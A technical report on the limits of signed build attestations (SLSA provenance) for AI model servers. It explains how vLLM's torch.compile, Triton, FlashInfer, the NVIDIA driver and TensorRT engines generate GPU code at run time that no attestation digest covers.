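# Code generated at run time in AI model servers and the limits of build attestation

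## What does a build attestation say about a model server, and what does it leave out?

A build attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a software file. It identifies the file by its digest, a short cryptographic hash that changes if any byte of the file changes, and records the file's provenance, meaning the inputs and process that produced it. An industry standard for such statements is SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. SLSA is meant to catch tampering between the source code that engineers reviewed and the program that runs. In the SolarWinds attack, one of the standard's motivating cases, intruders compromised a build platform and planted malicious behaviour in each build.

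A model server is a program that loads a trained AI model and answers requests with it. vLLM, an open-source server for large language models, is a common choice. The heavy arithmetic runs on GPUs, and compilers inside the server generate much of the GPU code on the machine where the server runs, for that machine's GPU. This happens after the publisher signs the build attestation, so the attestation cannot identify that code.

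### One image, from source to server

Publishers usually ship a model server as a container image, which bundles a program with its libraries and a minimal operating system. One example is *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3*, from the Linux vendor SUSE. The image for x86_64 processors is 5.7 GB and is marked as signed, with an attestation and a SHA-256 digest that begins d188a8d7.

In SLSA's model, a tenant (the team that owns the software) asks a build platform to run a build and passes it external parameters, typically a pointer to a source repository. The platform's control plane, which the tenant cannot control, fetches the first dependencies, sets up a build environment and starts the build. The tenant defines the build steps, which may do almost anything, including downloading more dependencies. The steps produce an artifact, in this case the image, and the control plane then issues a signed statement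 about the build.

The outer layout of that statement comes from in-toto, a framework for securing software supply chains, and SLSA defines its contents. Here is a shortened example for SUSE's image, in which only the digest is real. Plain descriptions replace the web identifiers and further digests found in a real statement. The parameters follow Docker's *SLSA definitions*, which cover Docker's build tool BuildKit, though SUSE may well use another tool.

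```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "vllm-openai",
      "digest": { "sha256": "d188a8d72e97..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "BuildKit container build",
      "externalParameters": {
        "configSource": { "uri": "source repository and tag",
                          "path": "Dockerfile" },
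        "request": { "args": { "target": "release" } }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "uri": "base image", "digest": { "sha256": "..." } },
        { "uri": "source repository", "digest": { "sha1": "..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": { "builder": { "id": "the build platform" } }
  }
}
```

The `subject` is what the statement is about. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a file matches a subject only by digest, and the name is optional. The statement does not cover a file whose digest is not listed there, regardless of the file's name or origin.

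The `builder` is the platform that ran the build. SLSA's provenance format defines its identifier as covering everything a verifier has to trust for the build to be faithful, including the hardware and the people who run the service.

The `externalParameters` are the values the tenant can set from outside: the repository, the Dockerfile (the file of build instructions) and the build arguments. SLSA treats these values as untrusted, so a verifier must compare them with the expected ones. If an attacker builds a doctored copy of the source on an uncompromised platform, the signature will be valid but the build will fail this comparison.

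The `resolvedDependencies` field lists the artifacts that the build fetched, such as the base image and the exact source commit. Even at its highest level, SLSA requires only a best effort to make this list complete, so a dependency's absence from it is weak evidence that the build didn't use it.

An attestation has no effect until somebody checks it. Many operators run their containers under Kubernetes, which manages them across a cluster of machines. There, an admission controller, a component that intercepts each request to start a container, can perform the check. For example, Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* validates signatures and attestations and can apply further rules to their contents. For SLSA provenance, the verifier looks up the signer in its list of trusted builders, confirms that the subject's digest matches the image's digest, and compares the build type and external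 parameters with the expected values.

One remaining problem is that people tend to request an image by a tag such as `0.13.0-5.3`, and a publisher or an intruder can later point the same tag at different bytes. Sigstore's controller resolves the tag to ensure that the image it admitted is the one that runs. According to SUSE's documentation, its own admission controller leaves this step to the policy writer. The verifying function returns a digest, and the policy must make sure that the container starts from that digest. Once the image is fixed in this way, the server holds exactly the bytes that left the build platform.

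### What the levels promise

SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of the specification, the current version, in November. Version 1.2 added a separate track for source code, and the Build track still has three levels above zero.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned and incomplete | Against mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit; forgery is trivial |
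| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A hardened platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build by insiders, other tenants or holders of stolen credentials |

Chainguard, a vendor of hardened images, states that its containers meet Level 3, the top level, and its catalogue includes the model server vLLM.

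The specification's guidance on assessing build platforms defines the promise in terms of an attacker's goal. Suppose a build with external parameters P produces an artifact with hash X, and a build with different parameters P′ produces one with hash Y. The attacker wants provenance that falsely lists P as the parameters for Y, and a Level 3 platform must make that very hard to get. A verified attestation therefore supports one claim, that this platform produced the bytes with hash X when run with parameters P.

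That claim is useful but narrow. It doesn't cover the quality of the code or the honesty of the publisher, and an artifact's level is independent of the levels of its dependencies. Even Level 3 assumes that the build platform is trustworthy. An image with an attestation can still have serious vulnerabilities. Next to the image's signature and attestation, SUSE's catalogue page lists a critical vulnerability in its copy of vLLM, which vLLM 0.14.1 fixes.

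### Code that arrives after the signature

In GPU programming, a kernel is a function that runs on the GPU. This report uses "the Linux kernel" for the core of the operating system, which is unrelated. Red Hat, another Linux vendor, likens GPU kernels to the optimized mathematics libraries that CPU programs use. A language model needs GPU kernels for attention, normalization, matrix multiplication and other operations, and the server loads them into the GPU through the driver.

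Ahead-of-time (AOT) compilation turns a kernel's source into a GPU binary before deployment. Red Hat compiles some of the kernels in its inference product this way, including FlashAttention and Marlin. It builds them from source it controls, pins their versions and signs them as part of the image. The image's digest includes these binaries, so an attestation of the image covers them fully. But the product packages vLLM, which compiles more kernels on the server by default.

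A just-in-time (JIT) compiler generates code on the machine that will run it, shortly before it runs. vLLM relies on torch.compile, the JIT compiler of the PyTorch machine-learning library, which captures a model's operations as a graph and generates optimized code for it. *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, by Govedič, Zou and colleagues, reports average speedups of 1.8 to 2 times across more than 80 models in PyTorch's own benchmark suite, without hand-written kernels. Much of the generated code is in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU kernels. According to Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache*, whenever a kernel runs with no stored copy available, Triton must parse the source, lower it through several intermediate forms, generate code for the target GPU and compile that code to a binary. Other libraries have their own JIT compilers. FlashInfer, which supplies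 attention kernels, compiles them for the GPU architecture present and, according to the cloud provider Vultr, needs NVIDIA's `nvcc` compiler on the server to do it.

The compiler makes some choices by autotuning, which means it prepares several implementations of one operation, times them on the actual GPU and keeps the fastest. It cannot make these choices until the hardware is available. The implementations may differ in block size, which is how large a piece of the data each group of GPU threads handles, or they may come from different libraries. For matrix multiplication, torch.compile can choose among Triton and NVIDIA's cuBLAS and CUTLASS.

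Run-time code is executable code created after the signed artifact is built, either at deployment or while the server runs. The definition excludes code compiled before shipping, which the attestation covers.

vLLM normally compiles code at deployment. On a cold start, the server compiles the model and saves the results in a cache directory, which it loads from on a warm start. According to vLLM's documentation, compilation is guaranteed to finish before the server takes its first request, because compiling during a request would stall the engine. This guarantee covers the torch.compile integration, not every JIT compiler that a server might load. An engine file that NVIDIA's TensorRT builds on the target machine is also code compiled at deployment.

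By default, torch.compile can compile code while the server is handling requests, because it may recompile whenever a condition of the original capture changes, such as the shape of the input. A user's request can then affect which code exists on the server. This code is harder to verify than code compiled at deployment, because there is no point at which the set of kernels is complete and an operator could take an inventory.

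Red Hat describes a related problem with precompiled kernels. Hugging Face, which hosts models and other machine-learning files, also distributes these kernels, and a small Python package can download them at first use. The thin image then passes the image scanner, although the binaries that end up in GPU memory are missing from the image's list of components. Their builder could still attest to these binaries in the usual way, because they were built elsewhere as ordinary files, whereas code generated at run time doesn't exist until the server is running.

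### The recipe and the product

The signed image does contain what the compilation starts from, namely the compilers and the source of the kernels. The licence list on Chainguard's page, for instance, names NVIDIA's compiler for PTX, the portable intermediate code from which NVIDIA's tools make GPU binaries. So the attestation covers the recipe. The product is another matter. Write E for everything outside the image that affects the compilation, and K for the digest of a resulting kernel. The server computes, in effect,

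K = digest(compile(image, E))

and no signed statement mentions K.

How much a verifier can infer about K from the image depends mostly on E. If the verifier knew E and the compilers were deterministic, having the image would be nearly as good as having K, because anyone could repeat the compilation elsewhere and compare the results. But E includes the GPU, the driver (which belongs to the host machine, not the image), the model's configuration, the operator's settings and, with autotuning, which candidate ran fastest. The verifier also has to trust that the compiler ran unmodified. The platform provides that assurance in a Level 3 build, but nobody provides it for compilation on the server.

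SLSA defines a build as a process that transforms input artifacts into output artifacts, so a server that compiles its kernels is running a build. This build produces no provenance, so it is at Build L0, a level intended for development and test software "built and run on the same machine, such as unit tests". A draft SLSA track is meant to detect tampering with the machines that execute builds, but its requirements are for hosted build platforms.

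One could object that the gap is smaller than this suggests. An intruder who can rewrite fresh kernels in a server's memory can usually rewrite the signed code beside them, and a build attestation never promised anything about memory. That seems right as far as it goes. Still, an auditor who suspects the shipped code has a reference digest to compare it with, and for the generated code there is none. Generated code also outlives the process that made it. Govedič and colleagues advise operators who add machines on demand to generate vLLM's cache directory once and share it among the instances. Compiled code then travels between machines much as a software release does, with no attestation unless the operator makes one. (SLSA's rule against poisoned build caches binds build platforms, not model servers.)

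### The same gap in Linux

Any system that verifies files and also permits JIT compilation has this problem. Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), for example, is a Linux security module that decides whether code may run. An administrator might write a policy that allows execution only for files on a disk volume with a valid signature. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* guide lists JIT-compiled code as a known limitation because a program generates it dynamically, so there is "no way for IPE to ensure the integrity of this code".

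When a program loads a library, it asks the Linux kernel to map a file into memory as executable. IPE intercepts the request and checks the file's properties, such as whether it came from the verified boot image or whether its digest or its volume's signature is the right one. A JIT compiler instead writes machine code into anonymous memory, which has no file behind it, and asks the kernel to make that memory executable. This request also reaches IPE, but with an empty file reference, as the design notes in the Linux kernel documentation explain. Because every trust property is a property of files, every one evaluates to false. In the guide's sample log, the entry for a refused library gives its path, device and file number, while the entry for a refused test program has question marks in all three places.

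A strict policy therefore blocks all JIT compilers, good or bad. Wu (2025), in *ipe support for anonymous memory and memfd*, proposed a policy property that would let administrators explicitly allow or deny anonymous memory, and conceded that allowing it enlarges the attack surface. The property would permit or block such memory without verifying the code in it. The current guide does not list this property.

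Hashing the anonymous memory when it becomes executable would not be enough either. The policy would have to include an expected hash for comparison, and the administrator wrote the policy before the code existed.

IPE has even less control over GPU kernels. It acts on system calls that start CPU programs or make CPU memory executable, but a GPU binary goes to the driver as data. Even a policy that stops every JIT compiler on the CPU has no rule that applies to that binary. IPE also misses scripts, because an interpreter opens and reads them like any other text. The Linux kernel now has a flag that lets an interpreter request a check before it runs a script, but this works only if the interpreter's developers add the call.

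## How does torch.compile turn signed Python into GPU code that nobody signed?

torch.compile turns a model's Python source, which is part of the signed image, into GPU binaries in four stages. TorchDynamo (Dynamo for short) captures the model's operations, AOTAutograd simplifies them, TorchInductor (Inductor) writes new source code, and Triton compiles the new source for the GPU. Each stage works on the output of the one before, so only Dynamo reads model code that the attestation covers.

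### From Python to a graph

Dynamo steps through a function's bytecode (the instructions that the Python interpreter runs) and records the operations on tensors, the arrays that hold a model's data. According to PyTorch's *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025), this produces a graph of the operations, residual bytecode for whatever the graph leaves out, and a list of guards, which are conditions that must hold for the graph and residual bytecode to be valid. If Dynamo meets a Python feature that it can't handle, it normally ends the graph, lets Python run the unsupported code, and starts another graph afterwards.

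Take a function that adds 1 to every element of a tensor:

```python
@torch.compile
def fn(x):
    return x + 1
```

PyTorch's *Ahead-of-Time Compilation with torch.compile* (2026) notes that the standard flow compiles a function on its first call, not when the program defines it. Suppose the first `x` is a 3 × 3 tensor. Dynamo records a guard on that size, and on each later call the runtime checks the guards before it reuses the compiled code. A 4 × 4 tensor fails the check. By default, as PyTorch's *torch.compile Troubleshooting* explains, the compiler then tries again with the size as a variable, and this second version also accepts a 5 × 5 tensor. A 1 × 1 tensor causes a third compilation, because the compiler treats sizes 0 and 1 as special cases. After these four calls, the process holds three versions of a one-line function, and other inputs would have produced a different set.

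### From the graph to new source code

AOTAutograd rewrites Dynamo's graph in terms of a smaller set of basic operations and removes in-place updates, which makes it safe for the next stage to reorder and merge operations. (The name comes from training, where this stage also works out the gradient computation in advance.)

Inductor then looks for operations to fuse. When two operations run as separate kernels, each reads its input from GPU memory and writes its result back, and for simple arithmetic the memory traffic takes longer than the arithmetic. A fused kernel reads once, does both operations and writes once. Inductor generates Triton source for each fused group. For the function above, the generated kernel looks roughly like this:

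```python
@triton.jit
def fused_add(in_ptr, out_ptr, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    v = tl.load(in_ptr + i, mask=i < n)
    tl.store(out_ptr + i, v + 1, mask=i < n)
```

Many copies of this kernel run at once, each on its own block of elements, and the mask stops the last copy from running past the end of the tensor. Inductor picks the value of `BLOCK` by rule of thumb or by autotuning, and that value becomes a constant in the binary.

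Inductor also writes a Python wrapper that allocates memory and launches the kernels in order. Some of the kernels it launches may be shipped ones, such as a matrix multiplication from cuBLAS. The wrapper itself is new code that runs on the CPU, and IPE misses it as it misses other scripts.

vLLM changes the graph before Inductor generates code from it. Its own compiler passes look for known patterns of operations and replace them with fused kernels, and vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* says that these switch on automatically at certain optimization levels. Govedič and colleagues add that users can supply passes of their own through the configuration, including passes that substitute one kernel for another, without touching vLLM's source. Two servers that start from the same image can therefore run different kernels because their operators chose different start-up options.

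Even with the standard passes, correct model code doesn't guarantee a correct kernel. vLLM's debugging guide warns that Inductor may, in rare cases, produce a wrong Triton kernel, and that the error may be silent.

### From Triton source to GPU instructions

Triton translates each kernel through several intermediate forms. Triton IR describes operations on whole blocks of data. Triton GPU IR also specifies how to spread those blocks over the GPU's threads. Triton then converts this to LLVM IR, the intermediate code used throughout the LLVM compiler toolkit, and then to PTX, NVIDIA's portable intermediate code. NVIDIA's assembler, `ptxas`, turns the PTX into a cubin, the binary for one GPU architecture. On AMD GPUs, other formats replace PTX and cubin.

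NVIDIA has built a way for Triton to compile to another intermediate language, CUDA Tile IR, instead of PTX. An environment variable switches between the two, and the image's digest would be the same either way.

| Stage | New code | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamo | Graph, rewritten bytecode, guards | Process memory; vLLM also saves the graph and the rewritten function to disk |
| AOTAutograd | Simplified graph | Process memory, with a cached copy on disk |
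| Inductor | Triton source and Python wrapper | Disk, from which the process loads it |
| Triton | Intermediate forms and cubin | Disk and process memory; the driver loads the cubin into the GPU |

By default, the files go into cache directories. According to Ulgen (2024), in *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile*, the usual location is a folder in `/tmp` whose name includes the username, while Triton on its own uses a folder in the user's home directory. Red Hat lists one file per kernel for each of Triton's stages, plus a metadata file. An operator can tell Triton to keep only the binary and the metadata, which saves up to 77% of the space but discards the human-readable forms. PyTorch also gives a short program that extracts all the stages, from Triton IR to cubin, from the compiled kernel object in memory and writes them to files. An auditor with access to the running process can therefore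 obtain the exact binary, but still has no reference digest for it.

The image's attestation covers the part of PyTorch's JIT stack that runs on the CPU, but nobody could predict a particular kernel by reading that code. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 181 files and 139,100 lines of source in that part of the stack.

### A Llama model in vLLM

vLLM's *torch.compile integration* guide follows one server through these stages with debug logging on. The command is `vllm serve meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B`, which serves a small language model from Meta.

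Dynamo starts at the model's `forward` function in `llama.py` and follows its calls into other files. The log lists 13 traced files, three from PyTorch and ten from vLLM, including the code for normalization, linear layers and activation functions. In a container deployment, all 13 would be in the signed image. About 15 seconds after tracing starts, the log lists two files that no image contains. `computation_graph.py` holds the captured graph, and `transformed_code.py` holds the function that replaces the original `forward` and passes the model's weights to the graph.

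Most of the graph's inputs are weights, whose shapes never change. The only size that varies is the number of tokens in the current batch, so vLLM captures one graph with that number as a variable. vLLM also requires Dynamo to capture the whole model without the graph breaks that torch.compile normally allows.

Attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, gets special treatment because it works with stored data of complicated shapes. vLLM wraps it in a custom operation that Dynamo doesn't look inside, and then cuts the graph at every attention operation. In the log this leaves 17 pieces for Inductor, numbered 0 to 16. Pieces 1 to 15 are the same computation, running from one layer's attention to the next layer's, and Inductor's output for them is a single file. With the piece before the first attention and the piece after the last, there are three unique subgraphs. The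 directory then looks like this, with the long file names cut short:

```text
torch_compile_cache/1517964802/rank_0_0/
    transformed_code.py      function that replaces the original
    computation_graph.py     captured graph, split at attention
    inductor_cache/
        iw/ciwzrk...py       before the first attention
        ly/clyfzx...py       between attentions, used 15 times
        tf/ctfftk...py       after the last attention
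```

Anyone can open the three files at the bottom and read the code that Inductor generated. Newer versions of vLLM save compiled artifacts in a binary format by default, so an operator who wants readable files must set `VLLM_COMPILE_CACHE_SAVE_FORMAT=unpacked`. In either format, the model compiles to a handful of generated files, so an inventory of them would be short.

The compiled graph also covers only part of the model. It ends before the final projection, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, and before sampling, which picks the token. Attention runs outside the graph, with kernels from other sources.

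### When the compiled graphs are final

vLLM's guarantee that compilation finishes before serving depends on a wrapper around torch.compile that drops all the guards. The first call triggers a single compilation, and after that Dynamo should never trace the model again. vLLM makes this call itself during start-up. An operator can ask for additional versions tuned to particular batch sizes, and vLLM compiles those before serving as well. By the time the first request arrives, the set of compiled graphs is closed, and an operator could hash every file in it.

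But the guards recorded the conditions under which the compiled code was valid, and without them the server doesn't check those conditions. vLLM drops all of them on the assumption that this is safe. Its debugging guide gives an example of model code that breaks this assumption by calling one function if the number of tokens is divisible by 128 and a different function otherwise. Dynamo follows only the branch that its example input takes. The guard would trigger a recompilation when a batch needed the other branch, but without it the server may use the wrong one. The guide lists silently incorrect results, explicit errors and illegal memory accesses among the possible symptoms.

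According to vLLM's guide, the default setting is for users who accept "potential unsafe dropping of guards for maximal performance". A stricter setting, `unbacked`, makes the compiler treat the token count as unknown, so the compiler can't add guards that depend on it. The resulting code may be slower because the compiler must use more general methods. An operator who plans to hash the graphs has some reason to prefer `unbacked`, because a digest identifies the code but doesn't show that it is valid for every batch.

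### Kernels that can still compile on a request

vLLM's guarantee applies only to these graphs. The server also uses Triton kernels that its developers wrote by hand, and their number is growing: vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes a newer core that prepares each batch's inputs with Triton kernels on the GPU. The source of these kernels is in the image, but Triton compiles them on the server when something first calls them.

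vLLM tries to make that happen early. At start-up, vLLM runs two dummy rounds, one that imitates the processing of prompts and one that imitates the generation of tokens, so that Triton compiles the kernels they use. This works only for kernels and input shapes that come up in those rounds. A contributor with the user name tdoublep (2026), in *Warmup Mamba2 SSD kernel*, found that the kernels for Mamba2, a type of layer that some models use alongside attention, went through autotuning on the first real request. The fix moved this work into start-up. Another contributor, arpera (2026), in *Add Triton kernel JIT compilation monitor for inference*, pointed to two further cases that came to light only after long investigation of why a first benchmark run differed from a second.

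So other kernels can compile on a first request, and vLLM added a monitor for this in May 2026. After warm-up, it logs a warning whenever it detects a new compilation in Triton or in two other GPU kernel languages, CuTeDSL and TileLang. With `--jit-monitor-mode=error`, it raises an error instead. The monitor is a tool for finding latency spikes, and it has limits as a security control. Its Triton hook runs after compilation, when the new binary already exists, and the monitor doesn't watch every compiler the server might use.

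FlashInfer is one that it doesn't monitor. FlashInfer supplies kernels for attention and sampling. It generates source code for the configuration at hand in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, and compiles it with `nvcc`. It stores the result in the user's home directory as a shared library, a file of executable code that a running program can load. In a thread on vLLM's forum, *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*, a user posted a log in which `vllm serve` calls `nvcc` to build FlashInfer's sampling code. Sampling is outside the compiled graph, so such a build doesn't contradict the guarantee, whenever it happens.

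A strict IPE policy that trusts only a signed volume would block a shared library, because the library is visible to the operating system, but it would not block Triton's cubins.

Operators can avoid most of FlashInfer's run-time compilation by installing two optional packages. According to FlashInfer's *Installation* guide, the core package compiles or downloads kernels on first use, but the optional packages provide most of them precompiled. An image that includes both packages may still have to generate some kernels at run time. Other libraries depend on run-time compilation more heavily. *DeepGEMM*, a matrix-multiplication library from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compiles all its kernels at run time. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, the company's Transformer Engine, a library of building blocks for language models, also compiles kernels as it runs. It uses NVRTC, a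 version of the CUDA compiler that a program can call from inside its own process.

### The driver's own compiler

Precompiled kernels can also turn into run-time code, because the NVIDIA driver contains a compiler. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that different GPU generations have different instruction sets, and that NVIDIA numbers the GPUs by compute capability. A cubin for capability 8.6 also runs on 8.9, but not on 8.0 or on anything in the 9 series. PTX is more portable because the driver can compile it for any GPU of the stated capability or higher, including GPUs that didn't exist when the publisher built the library.

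Publishers therefore often ship both cubins and PTX. NVIDIA gives the example of a file with cubins for capabilities 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6, plus PTX for 7.0. On a GPU of capability 8.0, the driver loads the matching cubin, and the attestation covers the exact instructions that run. On a Hopper GPU (capability 9.0), none of the cubins will load, so the driver compiles the PTX and the GPU runs instructions that are not in the signed file. An attestation therefore covers the final instructions of a precompiled kernel only if the image includes a cubin compatible with the installed GPU.

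Even then, the `CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT` setting can make the driver ignore any cubin in the application and compile the PTX instead, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Environment Variables*. The driver keeps its output in its own cache, `~/.nv/ComputeCache`, which has a default limit of 1 GiB on servers. If an operator disables this cache, NVIDIA says, the driver recompiles the PTX each time the application runs.

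vLLM doesn't control when the driver compiles PTX either. This may happen when the application starts or when the code is first used, possibly during a request. Because the driver belongs to the host, the signed image doesn't contain the compiler for this last step. Triton's kernels usually don't need this step, because Triton produces a cubin for the installed GPU before it calls the driver.

### What operators get in return

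The usual argument for all this is speed, and the speedup of about two times on PyTorch's own benchmarks suggests a large effect. In a model server the gain from torch.compile itself can be much smaller. A developer's benchmark in vLLM's repository measured the median latency of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on an NVIDIA B200 GPU:

| Configuration | Median latency |
|---|---|
| Neither torch.compile nor CUDA graphs | 1.037 s |
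| CUDA graphs only | 0.229 s |
| CUDA graphs and torch.compile | 0.210 s |

CUDA graphs record a sequence of kernel launches so that the server can replay it with little work on the CPU. They reuse existing kernels without generating new GPU instructions, and they account for nearly all of the improvement here. torch.compile took off a further 8%. These results come from one tiny model on one GPU, where launching kernels probably takes most of the time. Govedič and colleagues report gains of up to 15% from a single fusion pass that combines communication between GPUs with normalization.

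An operator who wants less unsigned code can set `-cc.mode=0`, which turns off torch.compile but keeps CUDA graphs. On the benchmark above, that would make responses about 9% slower. The handwritten Triton kernels and FlashInfer would still compile on the server at run time.

Convenience probably matters as much as speed. vLLM supports hundreds of models, and with a compiler, its developers don't have to write fused kernels for each model on each kind of GPU. But compiling slows start-up. Govedič and colleagues call start-up time a "huge pain point", especially for operators who add machines as demand rises. In Red Hat's benchmarks, a filled Triton cache made start-up about 30% faster, which is a strong incentive to keep and reuse compiled code.

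vLLM's developers have since begun to question the bargain. In a 2026 proposal, vLLM sets out a plan to stop relying on torch.compile for whole models, because it lengthens start-up and hasn't produced the best performance on the latest hardware. Developers would write the fused kernels by hand, which the proposal says AI coding agents have made much easier. Once they had ported all the models, vLLM would start to phase out its present torch.compile integration. This would help reviewers, because more of the kernels' source would sit in the repository and in the signed image. It wouldn't close the gap in the attestation. The new kernels would mostly be JIT kernels for particular models, and vLLM would still use torch.compile to fuse neighbouring operations where that helps, so the server would go on producing the final binaries itself.

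## Why is a TensorRT engine built for one GPU, and what does it contain?

NVIDIA's TensorRT turns a trained model into a single file, called an engine or plan, that holds the GPU code and most of the model's weights. The output of torch.compile, by contrast, is spread across several files and the server process's memory. An operator can hash and sign an engine like any other file. But by default an engine works only with the GPU model, operating system and TensorRT version it was built for, so operators often build it on their own hardware after the publisher has signed the release.

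### The builder and the runtime

NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes a build phase and a runtime phase. In the build phase, a program called the builder reads the model, often from a file in ONNX, an open format for exchanging models. For each layer, the builder sets up buffers for the inputs, outputs and weights, then times the applicable implementations, which NVIDIA calls tactics, on the GPU it is using. It writes the fastest tactic for each layer into the engine. In the runtime phase, a runtime library loads the engine into the application's process (NVIDIA calls this deserializing) and executes it on the GPU.

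Suppose a layer has three tactics, which take 41, 38 and 52 microseconds on an A100 GPU. The builder puts the second in the engine because it is the fastest. On a GPU with fewer processors, the first might be the fastest, and a GPU of another generation might be unable to run the second. The engine suits the A100 because the builder compared the tactics on that GPU and kept only the ones it selected.

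The builder's memory limit also affects which tactics it chooses. Some tactics need a lot of scratch memory, and by default the builder can use all of the GPU's memory for it. NVIDIA recommends a lower limit in production, but the builder then skips tactics that exceed it and may choose slower ones. Two operators with the same model and GPU can therefore get different kernels if they set different limits. One operator can also get different kernels from two builds, because other work on the GPU disturbs the timing.

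Those choices are fixed once the engine is built. NVIDIA promises that the same input in the same environment will produce the same output, except for two layer types. An input's position in a batch, or the other inputs in the batch, can still change the result slightly.

### What is in the file

| Part | What it is |
|---|---|
| Model graph | The operations and the connections between them |
| Compiled tactics | The GPU code that won the timing tests |
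| Weights | Almost all of the model's weights, some of them merged |
| Plugin references | The name, version, namespace and settings of each custom operation |
| Compatibility record | The TensorRT version and the GPU's compute capability |
| CPU code (optional) | A small copy of the runtime, or plugin libraries |

Weights take up nearly all the space in a TensorRT engine. In NVIDIA's figures for TensorRT 10.0, an engine for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model was 6,704.55 MB with its weights and 28.69 MB with most of them removed. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the two sizes were 66,341.7 MB and 60.61 MB. The code and the graph therefore make up less than half a percent of either full engine.

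Plugins are the main part of the running model that an engine's digest may not cover. A plugin is native code that adds an operation TensorRT lacks. According to NVIDIA's *Adding Custom Layers Using the C++ API*, the engine stores only the plugin's identity and settings. When the engine is loaded, the runtime searches its registry for a plugin with the same name, version and namespace, and passes it the stored settings. Two servers with identical engines can therefore run different code if their plugin libraries differ. If the library is in the signed image, the image's attestation covers it. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* tells operators to treat plugin libraries as carefully as application binaries.

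The other big difference from torch.compile is where the weights are stored. In vLLM, weights are inputs to the compiled graph and stay separate from the generated code, while a TensorRT engine contains both. The operator can therefore sign one nearly complete object, but the weights are harder to compare with an audited file.

### Why the engine often comes after the release

NVIDIA guarantees an engine only on the operating system, CPU architecture, GPU model and TensorRT version used to build it, but the runtime is slightly less strict. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*, the runtime rejects an engine if any part of the TensorRT version number differs, down to the build number, or if the compute capability differs. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *The engine plan file is generated on an incompatible device*, quotes the error for a compute capability mismatch, "expecting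 compute 7.0 got compute 8.6, please rebuild". Other differences, such as L2 cache size or multiprocessor count, only produce a warning, so an engine built on an RTX 4080 will usually run on an RTX 4090 with a small loss of speed.

These checks catch mistakes, not attacks. Anyone who forges an engine can fill in the expected version and compute capability.

A publisher who wants to ship finished engines must build one for each supported combination. For the 1.x versions of NIM, its line of packaged model servers, NVIDIA built engines in advance for popular data-centre GPUs, and the software selected these over the alternatives when other factors were equal. Customers with other hardware could use a "local build" profile, which downloaded the raw weights and compiled them on the customer's system.

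NVIDIA's *Caching Locally Built LLM NIM Engines* describes such a build for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a Kubernetes cluster. A job starts from NVIDIA's container image, builds the engine on one of the customer's GPUs, and stores it under a new profile marked `custom: "true"`. If the cluster has several kinds of GPU, the operator must pin the build job and the server to the same GPU product, such as `NVIDIA-A100-SXM4-80GB`. The image already has its digest and signature before the build, so neither covers the new engine. The new profile gets a hexadecimal identifier. NVIDIA describes these identifiers as hashes of the profile's contents, which are settings, so they cannot replace a digest of the engine.

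NIM has since moved away from this design for language models. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 2.0.1 describe a complete redesign with vLLM as the only backend, and those for version 2.1.7 list vLLM and SGLang, another open-source server. So the JIT compilers inside those servers matter more than engine files in current NIM containers. TensorRT is still in active development, and NVIDIA's download page lists version 11.5.0 as the latest.

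### Engines that fit more than one machine

Several build options relax the default limits.

| Option | What it permits | Effect on speed | Extra code or data to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version compatibility | Loading by later TensorRT versions | Can be slower | A copy of the runtime inside the engine, or a separate one |
| Hardware compatibility, Ampere and later | GPUs of NVIDIA's Ampere generation (2020) or newer | Can be slower, depending on the model | None in the file itself |
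| Hardware compatibility, same compute capability | Other GPUs with that capability | Generally a smaller loss than the Ampere option | None in the file itself |
| Refitting | Replacing weights without a rebuild | The builder loses some optimizations | The source of the new weights |
| Weight stripping | Shipping the engine without most of its weights | Little or none, by design | The file that supplies the weights later |

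Version compatibility allows an engine to run on newer versions of TensorRT, but not older ones. An engine built with version 8 can run on 10, and one built with 10 can run on 11, but according to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*, no other combination of different major versions is supported. For version compatibility, the builder includes a copy of the "lean runtime", a smaller version of the TensorRT library with only what version-compatible engines need, in the engine. The full runtime finds and loads this copy, which then runs the rest of the file.

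The engine then contains CPU code that runs inside the server's process. The application must set `engine_host_code_allowed` before TensorRT will load it, but the flag is only a declaration of the operator's trust in the file and doesn't verify anything. TensorRT can load the embedded library directly from memory on most systems, but it needs a temporary directory on Linux kernels before 3.17. Version 3.17 introduced memfd, a kind of file that exists only in memory, so TensorRT presumably uses that. A strict IPE policy that trusts only a signed volume should then block the library, even if the engine came from that volume.

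An operator can avoid this by leaving the lean runtime out of the engine and loading it from a separate file, which could be in the signed image. NVIDIA's *Refitting an Engine* advises using an absolute path that untrusted users can't write to.

Hardware compatibility lets one engine run on many GPUs, so it looks like the easiest option for a publisher who wants to sign finished code. The builder leaves out tactics that use architecture-specific instructions or need more shared memory than some GPUs have. But Ampere cubins won't run on Hopper or later GPUs. Unless the engine also holds cubins for those GPUs, the driver would have to compile PTX on the server, and the engine's digest wouldn't identify the compiled code.

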